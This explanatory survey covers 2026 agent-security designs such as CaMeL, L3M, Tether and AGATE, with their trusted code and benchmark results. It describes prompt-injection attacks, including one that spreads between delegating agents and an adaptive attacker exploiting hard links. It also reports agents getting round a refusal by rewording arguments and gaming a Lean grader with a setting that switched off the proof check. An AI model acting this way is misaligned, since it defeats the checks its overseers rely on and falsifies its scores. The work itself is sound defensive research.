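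Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads redirects its actions. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The planning model never sees the emails, web pages or files that the program will handle. A quarantined model reads those but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

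Suppose a user asks an agent to remind Bob that a meeting is at 3 p.m. The planning model writes a program that reads the team's "general" channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from the messages, and sends the reminder to that address. An attacker who posts "delete this channel" cannot get the channel deleted, because no step in the program deletes anything.

The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob, and the program would run as planned but send the reminder to the wrong person. To deal with this, CaMeL attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that inspects these records and allows or refuses the call. A policy could refuse to send anything to an address taken from a public channel. It would also refuse when the address was genuine, so someone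 has to decide whether blocking legitimate messages is worse than sending some to the wrong person.

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads can't add a tool call to the plan. The text can still change values and affect which branch of the program runs. The TCB for this guarantee includes the interpreter, the policies, the code that attaches the records, the tools, Python and the operating system. It also includes the parser that forces the quarantined model's answers into fixed formats. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes this parser in a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a desktop. CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. The quarantined model is outside the TCB because the design assumes that an attacker may control its answers. A different rule, that the agent does what the user asked, depends on the planning model because the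 interpreter can't check whether a program matches the request. The interpreter seems to have no published line count.

CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday jobs with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Operating a computer through its screen takes much more planning. In one test from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL increased the text the models read by 64% and the text they wrote about 35-fold. The defended agent was allowed five attempts at each task, which may explain some of the increase.

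CaMeL also needs a model that can write working programs. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a rival design for small models, describes a simple Slack task with no attack. CaMeL made 30 model calls with one small model without using any tools, and with another, its planning model returned no code. CapLite finished the task in four calls with both models. CaMeL did better against an attack that only tried to plant a sentence in the agent's final answer. CapLite repeated the sentence because its model had read a review containing it, whereas CaMeL's planning model never reads such text.

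CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so some useful rules are hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. They translate the agent's program into a diagram of all the states it could reach, and a model checker searches the diagram for violations before any tool runs. This adds the translator and the model checker to the TCB for these rules. The translation also simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

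### When CaMeL agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it can fail when agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. An attacker had hidden a request in the database to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into an instruction for a notification agent.

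The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans exactly, but the notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as instructions from its user. Its planning model therefore read the attacker's request and added a step that emailed the data out. Each agent's own guarantee held, but the attacker's text stopped counting as untrusted when it passed from one agent to another.

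Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new protocol. An attacker who knows about the gap between separate CaMeL agents can target it, so the 0.2% understates the risk. The new protocol also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but only modestly with the strongest models. All these tests ran without CaMeL's policies, so a rule against emailing outsiders might still have stopped the attack on the applicants' data.

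*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's design in a small formal language and proves a noninterference theorem, which limits what untrusted data can affect. In its example, an injected email can't change the subject or body of the agent's message, but it can change the recipient, because the quarantined model extracts the address from that email. As in the example with Bob, a policy has to check the address.

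### L3M: permissions as tokens

CaMeL controls what one plan may do, while L3M is a complete harness that limits what an agent may do whatever its plan. Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, who described it in *L3M* (September 2026), wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They assume that an attacker has already taken over the model, and try to ensure that the model still can't exceed the permissions a person gave the agent. Like seL4, L3M represents these permissions as tokens that other code can't forge.

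A web request shows how the tokens work. Suppose a person wants an agent to read papers from one online index.

1. The person writes a grant that names the index as the only host the agent may contact.
2. When the agent starts, the harness creates a network token that contains the host's name. If the grant had allowed no network access, there would be no token, and the harness would not offer the model a tool for fetching web pages.
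3. The model asks to fetch an address. The fetching tool needs the token to make a request, and it compares the address with the host in the token. A request to any other host fails here.
4. The tool passes the request to a provider, one of the few modules allowed to use the operating system. The provider checks the host again.
5. A small amount of C code makes the system call.

L3M's build process is meant to stop a tool from skipping these steps. It inspects the code and rejects any module that creates a token without permission or calls the operating system directly. This is a practical way to meet Anderson's requirement that the check run on every access.

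The token limits where a request goes but not what it contains, so an agent that can read a confidential file and search the index could put the file's contents into its searches. Eisenach and colleagues recommend splitting such work between an agent that can read the file and another that can use the network. For untrusted web pages, they suggest a temporary agent with no permissions that answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the main agent per question, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

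L3M's designers say that it trusts "a small base of code", together with the person who writes the grant and approves exceptions. Their list includes:

- the Lean proof checker and compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel
- Git and three other programs that the harness runs
- a set of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities
- the model provider's interface
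- the settings and the ledger of permissions

They don't publish a line count. The C files may be small, but Linux makes the total run to millions of lines.

### What Lean proves about L3M

The theorems are about individual checks in the code that runs, and each leaves something to other code or to people.

| What the researchers proved | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Other code has to catch links that lead outside them |
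| A new agent never gets more permissions than the parent that created it allows | A person can grant more later |
| The harness creates a token only for a permission in the grant | Build rules, not a proof, prevent forgery |
| A tool always goes to review if nobody can undo its effects and no token limits them | This holds only under the default settings, and the reviewer can be wrong |
| The harness can restore a file's earlier contents | Git must return exactly what it stored |

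Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem covers a whole session. They argue that the checks work together but say they have not proved it. They also have not proved that malicious Lean code can't affect the machine while the harness loads it. This matters because L3M lets agents write their own tools in Lean. The harness accepts such a tool only if it declares which permissions it needs and the agent already has them. Loading Lean code can itself run code, so the harness checks the file's structure before doing anything else with it.

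### L3M's results on Terminal-Bench

To measure how much these limits hurt performance, Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M and Claude Code on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Both used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
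| L3M with a shell, review off | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M with a shell and review | 43.2% | 12.81 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

In the versions without a shell, every tool was either reversible or limited by a token, so nothing needed review. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is the best measure of this restriction's effect, because the harness and the model stayed the same, and many users would find that drop too large.

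The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret. Nobody had tuned L3M's prompts or tools for this kind of work, and its standard shell has no network access, while Claude Code's did. The researchers chose tasks that Claude Code had typically finished within an hour in a public run, which may have helped Claude Code a little. With only 37 tasks, the results are also imprecise, and the small rise with review is probably chance.

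Review in L3M is a short debate between the agent and another model. The reviewer can suggest a safer tool, and the agent can withdraw its request or defend it. For the results in the table, the harness automatically refused the 2.4% of reviewed calls that a person would otherwise have had to settle. Review roughly doubled the number of model calls. The reviewer is in the TCB for any rule about what an agent does with the shell inside its sandbox, because the tokens don't distinguish one shell command from another.

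### Tether: trying a command before allowing it

OpenCode judges shell commands by their text. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each command in a disposable environment, then decides whether to let its effects become permanent. The researchers, most of them at Google, presented the system in November. It also uses information-flow control, which labels data by sensitivity and restricts where the data and any copies can go.

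1. Tether puts a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read existing files, but its changes go only into the layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds any outgoing network requests.
3. A component called Isolate translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate assumes that data may have moved between them.
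4. A policy engine written in Lean compares the actions with the rules and the current labels.
5. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In the researchers' example, an agent is allowed to upload status reports to GitHub but must keep servers.csv, a list of a company's equipment, private. The agent proposes three commands.

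| Command | The report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | Public | Allow |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a filter that checks only the command must allow both or refuse both. Tether can distinguish them because copying from servers.csv gave the report that file's label. Even if the agent first copied the data through five temporary files, the label would follow it.

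### Cedar and rules about past events

Cedar is a language for writing access rules. Its developers have a specification in Lean and test whether the Rust program that customers run gives the same answers. Cedar also has tools for proving what a policy allows. But it evaluates each request separately, so a rule that permits uploads of report.txt permits both uploads in the example. An application could give Cedar the file's current label with the request, but the code that keeps the label up to date would then be in the TCB.

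Dogwood, which Amazon introduced in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules about earlier events. A Dogwood rule can refuse the final upload if the agent copied servers.csv over the report in the past 24 hours. But Dogwood doesn't keep a label for each file, so it needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. With four kinds of action and up to three copies, that is 84 patterns, and an attacker can evade all of them by adding a fourth copy to the chain.

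Developers could instead write a rule that blocks uploads of any file written after the agent read servers.csv. This rule is short, but it would also block harmless reports. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison to show the advantages of their own design. A team with only a few carefully defined tools might still prefer Cedar, because Tether needs much more machinery to discover what a command did.

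That machinery is in Tether's TCB. The researchers list the host's operating-system kernel, the system-call tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that infers actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. The rules and the starting labels also belong on the list, because a mistake in either could let a confidential file out. The researchers don't say how many lines of code Tether has.

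### Tether's test results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained attacks, and others were ordinary work. The researchers also tested Claude Code's model reviewer, both with its usual instructions and with Tether's policy added.

| Benchmark and monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
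| MonitoringBenchHonest: Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: Claude Code's reviewer | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: reviewer with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena: Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena: Claude Code's reviewer | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena: reviewer with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 1.7% |

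Tether blocked every attack in this test, including some that the reviewer could not detect from the command line because they were hidden inside scripts. On LinuxArena, though, the reviewer with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and stopped about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents that edited protected system files without being asked to, for example while installing a package. Another 17 came from reading confidential files, often because a command searched every file on the machine.

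The 100% covers only attacks in which Tether could follow every action. The researchers left out runs that depended on services they could not imitate and runs they could not replay to the end. They also left out two large groups that Tether can't yet analyse properly, for which they give only percentages, not the number of runs.

| Kind of case left out | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
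| Someone has to judge the meaning of the content, as with malicious code in a file the agent may edit | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

Tether can block background processes and databases completely, but this would also stop legitimate work that needs them. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to those outside the main test. If they refer to all replayable runs, the main test covered at most 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena.

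The policy's development is another reason for caution. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tried them on benchmark runs and revised them until the policy met its safety requirements without blocking too much harmless work. They set each task's labels without using information about the attacks. But if they refined the general rules on the same runs they used for the results, Tether would probably do worse on new tasks. Replaying recordings also can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish its work after a refusal.

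A smaller test did use an attacker that could adapt. In ten tasks, a Gemini model tried to steal a confidential file or change a protected one, using only actions that Tether was designed to track. At first it succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers found gaps in Isolate, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file), and reduced the rate to zero over three versions. Tether also has to block io_uring, which its tracer can't track.

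### How AGATE and BenchShield declare what they trust

AGATE, the security layer that ties each approval to an exact set of arguments, also uses fixed rules instead of a model. Zhang and colleagues count its decision code, stored approvals and data records, log, and the adapters that connect it to each harness as part of the TCB. They also include the parts of the harness that intercept tool calls and report a user's approval. They leave out the rest of the harness, but note that doing so doesn't remove AGATE's dependence on those parts. The adapter they tested on OpenCode could record problems but not stop them. They don't report the size of the code.

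AGATE compares the contents of tool calls with material the agent has read, which lets some harmful calls through and blocks some harmless ones. In one test, after AGATE refused a call, the agent reworded the arguments and reached a simulated tool that permanently deletes mail. AGATE also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was reusing text for a legitimate purpose.

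*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to detect agents that cheat on benchmarks. It treats the agent as the adversary and protects the process that produces the agent's score. The TCB includes the evaluation machine, its operating system and container software, and the BenchShield components that validate settings, record evidence, isolate the scoring and issue verdicts. Language models help interpret the recorded evidence but can't delete or rewrite it.

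Zheng and colleagues say the trusted components should stay small and easy to audit. Of these groups, only theirs has published a code size. BenchShield's instrumentation adds 66 modules and 34,000 lines, but that includes code outside the TCB, so it is a poor measure of the trusted part's size.

### Does a smaller core have fewer flaws?

None of the work on CaMeL, L3M, Tether, AGATE, BenchShield or AgentKernel compares a smaller oversight core with a larger one on the same tasks and counts the flaws in each. The case for a small core still rests mainly on the history of kernels and browsers and the argument that people can check short programs more thoroughly.

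The existing comparisons don't isolate the effect of program size. L3M's tests show how much work an agent can do without a shell, but the harness had much the same code in every version. Tether's tests compare fixed rules with a language model. Tether's advantage on MonitoringBenchHonest may come from its labels, from observing what commands actually do, or from rules refined on the benchmark, none of which requires a small program.

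Most of the flaws researchers found were outside the parts with the strongest guarantees. Tether's flaws were in the code that infers actions, and CaMeL's was in how one agent passed text to another. This fits the pattern in seL4, where the serious flaws of 2026 were in code or assumptions that the proofs didn't cover. But Tether's testers were looking for gaps in Isolate, so the pattern partly reflects where people searched.

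A direct test would take fairly little work now that AI models can search for bugs. Researchers could write a policy engine of 2,000 lines, then make a second version by adding features that customers usually request until it reached 20,000 lines. Both versions would enforce the same policy on the same tasks. The researchers could give the same model equal time to attack each version and count the distinct ways it got past the rules. They could also check how many of the flaws were in the added features, and whether the smaller engine relied on other trusted code for difficult work.

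### Why a proved policy can still be wrong

A proof can show that a policy has a stated property, but not that its authors chose the right property or labelled the right files. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's 24-rule benchmark policy. That policy labels every file as public by default. If a company labels servers.csv as sensitive but forgets customers.csv, an agent can upload the customer list to any host that the policy doesn't block. All seven theorems still hold, because they protect the customer list only if it is labelled sensitive.

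Labelling every file as sensitive would avoid this mistake, but it would also stop the agent from uploading its harmless status report. Someone has to find a workable balance for each organisation. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux.

Even stating a property correctly can be difficult. L3M's designers wanted to prove that permissions only narrow as agents create other agents. The obvious version, that every permission an agent has is listed in the original agent's stored grant, is false. A new agent also gets access to its parent's own working branches in Git, which the stored grant doesn't list. The designers confirmed a counterexample in Lean and proved a more complicated statement instead. The formal work was valuable because the false version sounds right, but someone who reads only that "authority narrows"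 could still believe it.

The proof checker's settings need protection too. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. It submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off Lean's final check. The scoring program ran in isolation and rebuilt everything from scratch, but it used the submitted setting and gave the agent full marks.

If an agent edits L3M's source in a way that breaks a theorem, the program won't build, but the agent could get it to build by weakening the theorem too. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the theorems and tests, and check which assumptions each new proof uses.
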